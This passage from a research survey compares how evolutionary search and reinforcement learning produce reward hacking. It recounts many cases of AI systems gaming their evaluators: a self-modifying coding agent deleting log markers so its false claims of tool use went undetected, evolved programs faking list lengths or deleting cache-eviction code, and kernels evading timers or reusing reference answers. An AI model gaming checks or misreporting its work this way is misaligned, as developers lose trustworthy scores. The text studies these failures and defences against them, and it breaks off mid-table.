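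Some of that movement may not increase the reward. If training made a model start every answer with a different greeting, the KL divergence could rise a lot while the proxy reward and the hidden score stayed the same. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. The evolution strategy's low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment doesn't show that it optimised its reward less than GRPO did.

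PPO and best-of-n look more alike when plotted against proxy reward. At first, PPO had a larger gap between proxy reward and hidden score, but its hidden score later reached a higher peak. PPO would therefore have looked worse in a comparison that stopped early than in one that compared the peaks.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to PPO. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward but didn't measurably improve the hidden score, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

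### Best-of-n as one generation of evolution

Best-of-n resembles the first generation of a genetic algorithm, but it stops there instead of mutating the survivors and searching again. Gao and colleagues write that best-of-n searches "very locally around the initial policy".

Selection compounds when each round inherits the results of the last. Suppose someone retrains a model to give answers with exactly the same probabilities as best-of-16 sampling. Each new answer is then equivalent to the best of 16 from the original model, so the best of 16 new answers is equivalent to the best of 256 original ones. A third round is equivalent to the best of 4,096. According to the formula, the KL divergence from the original model rises from 1.84 nats to 4.55 and then 7.32, although each round compares only 16 answers.

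A search with inheritance could reach overoptimisation after a few generations, even if a single generation stayed well short of it. Mutation can also produce candidates that the original model would almost never write. Gao and colleagues didn't test an evolutionary algorithm over several generations, and their best-of-n curve can't predict where the hidden score would peak in such a search.

### Later work on the curves

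Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192.

The highest hidden score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for the plain logarithm and only 57.1% for a straight-line relationship with the number of comparisons. The results couldn't separate the two logarithmic rules for that proxy, but they favoured the square root for the larger proxies when the labels contained no noise.

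Aouad and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model with bell-shaped rewards, that the gain can't exceed a limit proportional to

√(the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Extra data helps only slowly. Ignoring the constants, doubling the limit means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

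The study gave more weight to high-reward answers in a fixed sample instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. The weights followed the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so the results leave out any drift that real training adds. Aouad and colleagues also cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall from overoptimisation in methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

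### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

Overoptimisation may be harder to foresee than the smooth curves suggest. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases in which the hidden score dropped abruptly as agents became more capable. They built nine flawed proxies by hand for four simulated tasks and trained agents on each with gradient-based reinforcement learning. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

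| Task | Proxies tested | Hidden score fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road, and they no longer had to slow down. It also raised the average journey time, because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

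The insulin agent changed more gradually. Its proxy reward was for reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the hidden score measured the patient's total costs. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting a saving of $1,350 for each avoided hospital visit. This counts as gaming only if the patient cares more about cost than risk.

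Like larger networks, longer training and more precise actions increase optimisation. In Riverraid, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying did no harm as networks grew, but training an agent on it for longer first raised the hidden score and then lowered it. In the traffic task, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely reduced the hidden score while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

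Most of the proxies correlated positively with the hidden score even after training, so a designer who had checked the correlation would probably have approved them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect gaming by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

### More capable models don't always game more

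Recent tests with language models, by contrast, often show less gaming in stronger or larger models. In the coding tests of Zhao and colleagues, weaker models had larger gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking as models grew. The lowest rate, 11.9%, came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a reward that took the correct answer into account.

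These results are compatible with Pan and colleagues' if gaming depends on whether the intended behaviour can score as high as an exploit. In Pan and colleagues' motorway task, stopping the cars gave more proxy reward than letting them merge, so better optimisation favoured stopping them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a correct program passes all the visible tests, so a model that can write one cannot score higher by cheating.

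*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes models that learned to solve tasks honestly during reinforcement learning and then returned to hacking. When the researchers made the tasks easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct stayed honest, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still returned to hacking. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

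Cheating can also begin without a visible drop in the true reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward fell when cheating began in two models, but in two others it only stopped rising, so a developer watching only for a fall would have missed the cheating in those two.

### Loopholes in 72 rule systems

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests reinforcement learning and evolved prompts on SocioHack, a benchmark of 72 simulated rule systems in three sets:

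- **Historical (32).** These reconstruct real regulations as they stood before legislators, courts or companies closed known loopholes. They cover insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, among other subjects.
- **Synthetic (20).** These are invented regulations with planted loopholes.
- **Fictional (20).** These move the synthetic regulations, loopholes included, to imaginary worlds.

A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan to earn a high score. The prompt contains no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translates the plan into actions, simulates the consequences and calculates the score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, so later plans can't reuse it. Reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO updates the first model's weights after each round.

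The study also tests three other methods, each limited to the same number of plans. Best-of-n generates all its plans in one pass, without receiving any new rules. IterPrompt receives the growing list of rules but leaves the model unchanged. EvoPrompt keeps a population of prompts, which a language model combines and mutates. The table shows recall, the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

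| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| IterPrompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

On the historical set, reinforcement learning also had the highest precision, with about 91% of its strategies matching a known loophole, compared with 79% for EvoPrompt. But its lead in recall disappeared on the synthetic set, and on the fictional set both EvoPrompt and best-of-n beat it by more than seven points. The paper's explanation is that planted loopholes are easy to exhaust, whereas on real regulations a search does better if it keeps adapting as loopholes close.

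Reinforcement learning's lead over EvoPrompt on the historical set came mostly from strategies found after the first. Counting only the first strategy each method found, recall was 44.37% for reinforcement learning and 43.44% for EvoPrompt. After five strategies, recall was 57.19% and 50.31%.

Recall measures how many kinds of loophole a method finds, not how often its plans use them. A single broad plan can also raise recall by matching many loopholes. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten known loopholes. It combined hidden-city tickets (booking a longer, cheaper route and getting off at the stopover), hand luggage only, and a warning not to use a frequent-flyer account. The judge, another language model, agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases, but the paper acknowledges that the judge may give broad plans too much credit.

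### Learning or evolution?

The comparison with EvoPrompt has a serious confound, because only reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. If reinforcement learning finds more loopholes, the reason could be that it uses gradients instead of evolution, or that it updates the weights at all. The paper credits the weight updates. An evolution strategy that changed the weights in response to the same scores would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

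Comparisons are cleaner among the methods with fixed weights. EvoPrompt found more loopholes than IterPrompt on all three sets, by about 6 to 11 points, so evolving the prompts seems to have helped an iterative search. EvoPrompt was clearly ahead of best-of-n, which draws one large sample from an unchanged model, only on the synthetic set. On the other two sets, best-of-n found about as many loopholes.

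The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, also produced different kinds of strategies from reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 4, a language model rated EvoPrompt's historical strategies 2.9 for severity and 1.9 for feasibility, while those from reinforcement learning scored 1.9 for severity and 2.8 for feasibility. According to the paper, EvoPrompt's strategies often included invented institutional details that made them sound serious but impractical. The ranking of the two methods would therefore depend on whether severe or feasible exploits were counted.

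Another result complicates the ranking on the invented rule systems. Reinforcement learning trained only on the historical set found more loopholes in the other two sets than reinforcement learning trained on those sets. The best saved version of the model led by more than 15 points on both sets, which would put it ahead of every method in the table. But picking the best version by its test results overstates the method's performance.

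### Longer training, heavier penalties and other defences

The study extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five historical systems. In three of them, the highest score came by round 12, but the number of loopholes found kept growing, reaching 65 for airline tickets and 64 for drug patents. Many later plans repeated earlier tricks, reworded to comply with the new rules. Someone tracking only the score would therefore have thought the search had finished.

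Heavier penalties did little to stop specification gaming. The researchers multiplied every negative term in the scoring schemes by factors from 0 to 20. In a social-media system, for example, losing an account normally deducts 100 points, and at the highest setting it would deduct 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole, but recall stayed roughly flat. One reason may be that a plan that follows the letter of the rules often incurs no penalty. Another may be that the training reward depends partly on how a plan ranks against others in its group, so a larger penalty matters mainly when it changes the ranking.

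The paper also reports tests of several training changes on three historical systems, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. The table shows the average share of known loopholes that the model still found.

| Change to training | Share found |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0, no KL penalty) | 0.70 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.70 |
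| Temperature 1.5 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, five strengths | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Bonus for varied answers, three strengths | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Resetting the trained weights every three steps | 0.67 |

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.3 had the largest effect, cutting the share of known loopholes found from 0.70 to 0.57. If each system has ten known loopholes, as the airline system does, that is a drop from 21 out of 30 to 17, which could easily be due to chance. The strongest KL penalty did no better than having none.

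The share of loopholes found never fell as temperature, and with it randomness, increased. This pattern is more suggestive than any single result, and it fits Qiu and colleagues' argument that randomness at every token helps reinforcement learning come across exploits, but three systems are too few to confirm it.

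## When a language model writes the mutations

EvoPrompt, in the SocioHack experiments, evolved the instructions for a model. LLM-driven program evolution works on programs instead, and its best-known system is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It works in a loop:

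1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which AlphaEvolve can run but not change.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, along with the description and any advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes edits to a program.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores the result.
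5. The program goes into the database with its score, and the high scorers become the basis of later programs.

A run can take several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, as Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues report in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the evolved program searches for a solution instead of writing one down. It has a time limit (100 seconds, for example) and starts from the best solution found so far. A single call to the language model can set off a numerical search through millions of candidates. The evolutionary search and the program's own search maximise the same score, so either can find a flaw in it.

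### A list with a false length

Unlike GenProg, a language model is trained on a lot of code, including tests, and can make several coordinated changes in one edit. Random mutation would almost never find an exploit that needs several changes at once, because the partial versions receive no reward.

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Python lets programmers define a new type of list with its own rule for calculating length. If a score depended on the number of points in a set, for instance, a list of three points could return a length of a million.

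Locking the evaluator does not prevent this, because the false information comes from the object that the evaluator measures. This is RF-input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terminology. Copying the result into an ordinary list before measuring it would defeat this particular trick, but the user would have to anticipate it.

Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, and they attribute the ingenuity of some hacks to the language model. Their evidence is interviews and messages, not a count of cases.

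### How one program becomes everyone's parent

An exploit does more damage if later programs descend from it. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe Vesper, a system that replaces the single call to a language model with a coding agent. They tested it on circle packing, which here means fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

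Vesper keeps five populations, called islands, of up to five programs each. It draws each new program's parent from the top 20% of scores with probability 0.7, and otherwise from the rest. In a full island, the top 20% is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs. After every 50 programs, Vesper copies the top scorers to neighbouring islands, so the exploit could reach all five islands within a few rounds.

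As in the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, only the rank of the score matters, but their top group held many networks and this one holds only one program. A legitimate program could overtake an exploit that scored slightly too high, but never one that scored ten billion, and some of the scores in Vesper's runs were higher than that.

The language model can make the takeover worse. It reads the parent's code, so it can copy or refine any working exploit there. OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, also puts the three highest-scoring programs into its prompts, so an exploit can influence programs that don't descend from it. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each new program has to improve on the best solution so far. If that solution is invalid but has an inflated score, every later search starts from it.

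### Loose checks in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. One such flaw was a check that tested a condition at a limited number of points, although the condition had to hold everywhere.

For example, a problem might require a function that is never negative, and the evaluator might test it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

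f(x) = 1 − 2 sin²(10πx)

equals 1 at every one of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them it equals −1. If negative values improve the score, a numerical optimiser will push the function below zero wherever the evaluator doesn't look. The language model need not know about the gap, because the program it wrote can find it by trial and error.

A finer grid makes such gaps smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Georgiev and colleagues also mention a weakness in evaluators that rely on a cheap language model, which can give wrong answers. In their general account of the cheating, they don't say how many of the 67 problems it affected.

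OpenEvolve's evaluator for circle packing lets circles overlap, or stick out of the square, by up to one millionth, according to *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025). They corrected for this by shrinking the circles slightly. Taking a millionth off each of the 26 radii lowers their sum by 0.000026. ThetaEvolve's best packing beat AlphaEvolve's by about 0.00012, so the tolerance can't account for the lead. Wang, Su and colleagues also found several typos in AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for another problem, which had changed the problem being evaluated.

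Users also loosen scores on purpose. Georgiev and colleagues found that a score that changes gradually often guides the search better than one that counts only complete successes. One mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study wanted partial credit for a set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) that came close to cutting every edge of a shape, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Like the shaping rewards for robots, such a score guides the search but no longer matches the aim exactly. Recording the best solution with no violations as a separate score makes the mismatch visible.

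### A cache policy that discarded nothing

Some exploits need no ingenuity. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to save memory in language models. While processing a prompt, a model stores data about every token in its key-value (KV) cache, and an eviction policy decides which tokens to drop. The evolved programs had to score the tokens and return a list of those to keep. Their fitness was the model's accuracy on long-document tests with the smaller cache.

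Two of four runs produced policies that kept every token in the cache, though they were supposed to discard 88% of it. These policies seemed almost perfect because the model scored 95.6 with them, against 95.7 with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious and discovered the problem by checking which tokens the policies kept.

The original code sorted the tokens so that the best k came last, then kept only those k. The language model had deleted the five characters that discarded the rest. The evaluator never compared the list's length with the permitted cache size, so the policy got full credit for accuracy without saving any memory. Once the researchers restored the deleted code, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The project's best policy, from a different run, scored 84.6.

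In a later run of 1,500 steps, such an exploit replaced a legitimate program. The legitimate program was the best at step 1,073, with a score of 90.7 on a slightly easier setting that discards 83% of the cache. It used the same three signals as the project's best policy, which scored 91.2, although the run had started from a very different design. By step 1,264, it had been replaced by a program that scored 95.6. The new program had dropped the same five characters, this time from a function marked as off limits in the code comments.

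OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't tell the language model about the marks, and the software that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. The model therefore broke no instruction in its prompt, although a careful reader of the code would have seen the comments. There is also no reason to think that the model meant to cheat. Random mutation often deletes a few characters, and many of GenProg's accepted patches also worked by deletion.

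Poudel and colleagues now treat a list of the wrong length as invalid output, so it never enters the database. If they treated it as a weak policy, it could still become a parent.

### Missing markers and missing replies

The 2025 paper "Darwin Gödel Machine" introduced a system that evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in which an agent claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it hadn't. Their check used markers in the agent's log to detect these false claims. One variant removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then found no false claims and gave the variant a perfect score, although the fault remained.

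The markers were part of the code the agent could edit, like the cut-off in the cache experiment. AlphaEvolve separates the program from the evaluator, but this protects only the evaluator's side. If the evaluator depends on a log that the candidate writes, the candidate controls part of its own score.

An evaluator can also count a failure as a success. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve for two searches. The first was for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The second was for test prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some early runs of the second search favoured prompts that left the model unable to reply, because the metric counted a missing reply as a success. Counting it as a failure reduced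 the problem.

The search for probes had a different weakness. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the results of training a probe depend partly on its random starting values. Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement came from selecting lucky starts. The evolved probes improved less on the test data than on the data used for selection. This is overfitting to noise, not an exploit of a badly written metric. The researchers reduced it by training each design several times to average out some of the luck.

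### GPU kernels under evolution and reinforcement learning

Writing GPU kernels is one of the few tasks on which both evolution and reinforcement learning have produced well-documented exploits. A kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a common benchmark with 250 tasks, supplies a reference program for each operation. A new kernel has to produce the same output faster. Exploits can therefore target the output check or the timer.

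In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system in which language models write and improve kernels. The company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside readers tested the kernels and found that some of the gains weren't real. One user measured a threefold slowdown where the system had reported a large speedup. The evaluator had left the reference program's answer in memory, and a kernel could return that answer as its own output without computing it. Sakana AI acknowledged that this had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases".

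*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system, trained by reinforcement learning on the same benchmark, that mainly exploited the timer. A graphics processor can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but the evaluator timed only the main one. The model learned to put work on extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. Of 250 kernels, 82 (32.8%) did this, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Other kernels saved an answer and returned it when the same input recurred, or made the task smaller by changing settings such as the number of inputs processed together.

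*Kevin* (2025) also used reinforcement learning, letting a model revise each kernel over several attempts. In experiments with smaller models, some answers copied the reference program, and others wrapped a faulty kernel in code that fell back on the reference when the kernel failed. The output was correct, but the model had written no useful kernel. The researchers then gave no reward to answers that relied on the reference library's own operations.

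The loopholes reported for the three systems differ, though two are similar. The AI CUDA Engineer's kernels took an answer that the reference program had left in memory, and some of CUDA-L1's kernels returned an answer that they had saved earlier. Both got credit for a calculation they didn't do during the timed run. The timer exploit appears only in the account of CUDA-L1, and the fallback on the reference only in the account of Kevin.

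These differences can't be attributed to evolution or reinforcement learning, because the projects used different language models and different versions of the evaluator. An exploit can appear only where the evaluator has the matching flaw, and a small model that can't write a fast kernel gains more from copying the reference than a large one that can. The two families also overlap, since CUDA-L1 puts earlier kernels and their speeds into the model's prompt, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs.

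The rates also cannot be compared, because CUDA-L1 reports 82 out of 250 while Sakana AI reports only a "number of cases". The kernel cases do show that both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can exploit a correctness check on this task.

### Training the model inside the loop

ThetaEvolve combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve leaves its language model unchanged, so the results of its search are stored only in the database, whereas ThetaEvolve also trains the model. At each step, it picks 32 parent programs and has the model write 16 new versions of each. The 512 scores determine which programs the database keeps and also serve as rewards for updating the model with GRPO, without a KL penalty.

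This creates a loophole that neither part has on its own terms. In plain evolution, an exact copy of the best program wastes an evaluation but gains nothing. Under reinforcement learning, the copy earns the same high reward as the original, while an honest attempt to improve on a near-record solution will usually earn less. The model would learn to copy. ThetaEvolve therefore replaces the score with a penalty in these cases:

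| Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Contains no edits | −0.4 |
| Leaves the program unchanged | −0.3 |
| Program crashes, runs out of time or gives no solution | −0.2 |
| Solution breaks the rules, such as by overlapping circles | −0.1 |
| Anything else | Its score, rescaled for some problems |

It also penalises any program that is identical, apart from comments, to one already in the database. A copy with trivial changes to the code might still avoid the penalty.

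Deleting an exploit from such a system's database would stop it from becoming a parent, but the model might already have learned to write it. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on one problem made faster progress on others, so a habit of probing for weak checks could also transfer. This is a conjecture, since they compared only the quality of solutions. They say that preparing such a search begins with an "unhackable evaluator", which a person has to design by hand.

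Training improved scores on average across two models and four problems. A developer who wants those gains can limit the risk by checking programs both before they enter the database and before their scores are used in the training update. Checking only before programs enter the database would mean that training still rewards the exploit.

### A critique agent before the run

A full AlphaEvolve run needs thousands of calls to a language model, so it is cheaper to find a loophole before the run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues built an interface that lets users test the starting program and the evaluator first. A critique agent, a language model prompted with a list of known reward-hacking patterns, reads the set-up and points out likely flaws.

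Users found the critique agent's warnings helpful, and Bäuerle and colleagues judge it effective against common hacks. They didn't compare experiments with and without it, so its effect on the rate of hacking is unknown. Hacks remained common after it was introduced, and one user said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. One would expect this from a check based on known patterns. The agent might warn about a missing length check, but it reads the evaluator before the search has produced the new type of list that will fool the evaluator.

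The mathematicians dealt with the remaining loopholes by running short experiments, checking the results, fixing the evaluator and starting again. Kramár and colleagues recommend a similar procedure. They begin with a small run, check measures that the search doesn't optimise, and work out why those lag behind before starting a larger run. A small run covers fewer programs, however, so it may miss an exploit that would turn up in the larger one.

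### Vesper's second agent

Vesper checks programs during the search. After the evaluator has scored a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A program flagged as an exploit can't become a parent. In the experiment, the second agent ran on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the smaller of the two models, whichever model wrote the programs.

Each set-up had two runs with the same token budget. The table covers the set-ups in which the agents had no access to a record of earlier attempts. The number of programs is an average, and each score is from the better of the two runs.

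| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest score recorded | Best score after removing those above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | n/a | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | n/a | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

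The second agent kept absurd scores out of the results, but it didn't lead to better packings. When the agents could consult earlier attempts, the larger model's best score was 2.63110 with detection and 2.63599 without it, and the smaller model's was also lower with detection. Across the four comparisons, the best score was lower with detection in three and the same in one. Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection helped the larger model, but it helped only in distinguishing the search's real best score from a false one.

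Detection uses tokens, and with the larger model it reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. That may explain the lower scores, although two runs are too few to rule out chance. The high scores without detection are more surprising, because an exploit with a score above ten billion should have dominated the choice of parents on its island. Perhaps the good packing came first, or from an island that the exploit hadn't reached. Reporting the better of two runs could also hide a run that an exploit had ruined.

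For circle packing, a line of arithmetic would have caught the grossest exploits at almost no cost. The circles have to fit into an area of 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. The sum of 26 radii therefore can't exceed

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

and any higher score must be false. The second agent is more useful for exploits that score below this limit, and for problems where nobody knows a limit.

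Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. The larger model's flagged share was 7.8%, or 16.6% when it could consult earlier attempts, while the smaller model's was zero in both cases. These shares include any false alarms and omit any hacks the second agent missed. But the scores recorded without detection also support the conclusion, because the smaller model never produced an impossible score.

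Still, the conclusion rests on two models and one task, and another comparison in the same experiment suggests that opportunity matters too. OpenEvolve used gpt-5.2-codex to write about 1,500 programs per run through single calls, without letting it run code or explore files. The model produced no impossible scores there, and the highest recorded was 2.54. In Vesper, the same model worked as an agent in a folder that held both the program and the evaluation code.

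Poudel and colleagues advise using a stronger reasoning model to write the mutations, arguing that it would be more likely to respect limits that the software doesn't enforce. They didn't test this, and Vesper's results give some reason to doubt it. A stronger model may be better both at understanding a restriction and at finding a way to score without solving the problem. Testing the advice would require running several models with the same file access and stating a rule in the prompt in half of the runs.

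## Whether diversity and open-ended search reduce gaming

In Vesper, an exploit with the highest score on its island would become the parent of most later programs there. Some evolutionary algorithms weaken this effect by favouring candidates that behave differently from the rest. One of them, novelty search, ignores the score, which suggests there is nothing to game.

### Novelty search and the case against objectives

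Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search. It summarises each candidate's behaviour in a behaviour descriptor, a list of measurements such as the place where a robot ends up in a maze. A candidate's novelty is its mean distance from the k nearest behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances of 1, 2 and 6, the novelty is the average distance, 3. The most novel candidates become parents.

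Lehman and Stanley argue that an objective can steer a search away from the steps that lead to that objective. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and its fitness is how close it gets to the exit. The search may get stuck in a dead end beside the exit, because every route out of the dead end first leads away from the exit. Novelty search leaves the dead end once the dead end is no longer new. Nilsen (2021) explains in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* that novelty search outperforms searches with an objective on such problems but struggles when the range of possible behaviours is large and unconstrained. In a maze without walls, it can keep finding new but useless places.

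This argument is about search getting stuck, but a search can get stuck on a behavior that also games the reward, as happened when robots trained with OpenAI-ES stood still. Novelty search would probably have kept no more than one of these robots, because they all behaved alike.

A search without an objective can still be gamed. The researcher still wants something from it, such as a robot that can leave the maze, and the search still maximises a number, the distance between descriptors. The descriptor is therefore part of the specification. If it records only where the robot ends up, a robot that reaches a new place by slipping through a wall gets the same novelty score as one that walks there.

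### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search brings fitness back but limits which candidates compete. Nilsen tested two such algorithms. In his version of novelty search with local competition (NSLC), a new candidate survives if its novelty exceeds a threshold or if it has higher fitness than its nearest neighbours in behaviour. MAP-Elites divides the space of behaviours into cells and works as follows:

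1. It creates some random candidates, measures the fitness and behaviour of each, and puts them in the matching cells.
2. It picks a candidate at random from the filled cells and mutates it.
3. It measures the new candidate's fitness and behaviour and finds its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, or the new candidate has higher fitness than the occupant, the new candidate takes the cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
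5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the filled cells, so an exploit with a very high score is no more likely to be picked than a candidate with a low one. But each cell keeps only its fittest candidate, so a legitimate solution is lost if an exploit with higher fitness lands in its cell. Whether that can happen depends on the descriptor, which assigns candidates to cells.

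*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task that illustrates this. An agent on a small grid has to reach a goal, but a box blocks the direct path. The agent can get there fastest by pushing the box down into a corner, but then nobody can move it back. The hidden score deducts ten points for this, while the visible reward doesn't. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which tests an agent on this and four other gridworlds, gives the scores for both routes.

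| Route | Visible reward | Hidden score | Agent ends | Box ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box down | 45 | 35 | At the goal | In a corner |
| Pushes the box sideways | 43 | 43 | At the goal | Where it can be moved back |

If the descriptor is the agent's final position, both routes fall into the same cell, and MAP-Elites discards the safe one because it scores two points lower. If the descriptor is the box's final position, MAP-Elites can keep both. But a designer would probably choose the box's position only after realising that the box mattered, and could then have added a penalty to the reward instead.

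Nilsen describes how Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find gaits for a legged robot that might be damaged. To imitate a broken leg, they looked for gaits in which the foot of that leg never touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk with all its feet in the air, but MAP-Elites found a gait in which it walked on its elbows. Nilsen counts this as a solution that exceeded expectations. It would have been an exploit if the designers had also wanted to protect the elbows, since the search's descriptor measured only contact with the feet.

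### Two gridworlds in which tampering pays

Nilsen ran the most direct test of whether diversity protects against gaming. He used two gridworlds with 100-step episodes and a hidden safety score. In both, the agent can earn far more reward by tampering than by doing the task.

Rocks and Diamonds is a version of Everitt and colleagues' grid, with one diamond and three rocks. At every step, the agent gains a point if the diamond is in the goal area and loses a point for each rock there. One switch reverses the sign of the reward for rocks, and another does the same for the diamond. An agent that steps on the rock switch and then pushes everything into the goal area earns four points per step, while its safety score falls by two.

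In Tomato Watering, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many plants look watered to the agent, while the safety score counts how many actually are. When the agent stands on one particular tile, its view changes so that every plant looks watered.

| | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|
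| Highest reward with tampering | 300 | about 54 |
| Score of a good honest agent | 93 | about 15 |
| What tampering takes | A switch, then pushing rocks and the diamond | Walking to one tile and staying there |

NEAT, novelty search, NSLC and MAP-Elites each evolved small neural networks to control the agent, using the same kinds of mutation and crossover. NEAT, an older method for evolving networks, selects by reward. It protects networks with unusual structures, but not those with unusual behaviour. Each algorithm had ten runs of one million evaluations per task, and none used the safety score.

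Nilsen gave the three diversity algorithms two kinds of descriptor. The task-specific descriptors recorded the final positions of the rocks and the diamond in one task, and the number of plants watered and positions visited in the other. The generic descriptor used no knowledge of the task, and for novelty search and NSLC it was the list of all 100 moves. MAP-Elites used counts of the four kinds of move instead, because it can't divide a space with so many dimensions into a manageable number of cells.

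### Which populations kept an honest agent

| Algorithm and descriptor | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT (no descriptor) | No safe agent in any final population | Safety scores low throughout |
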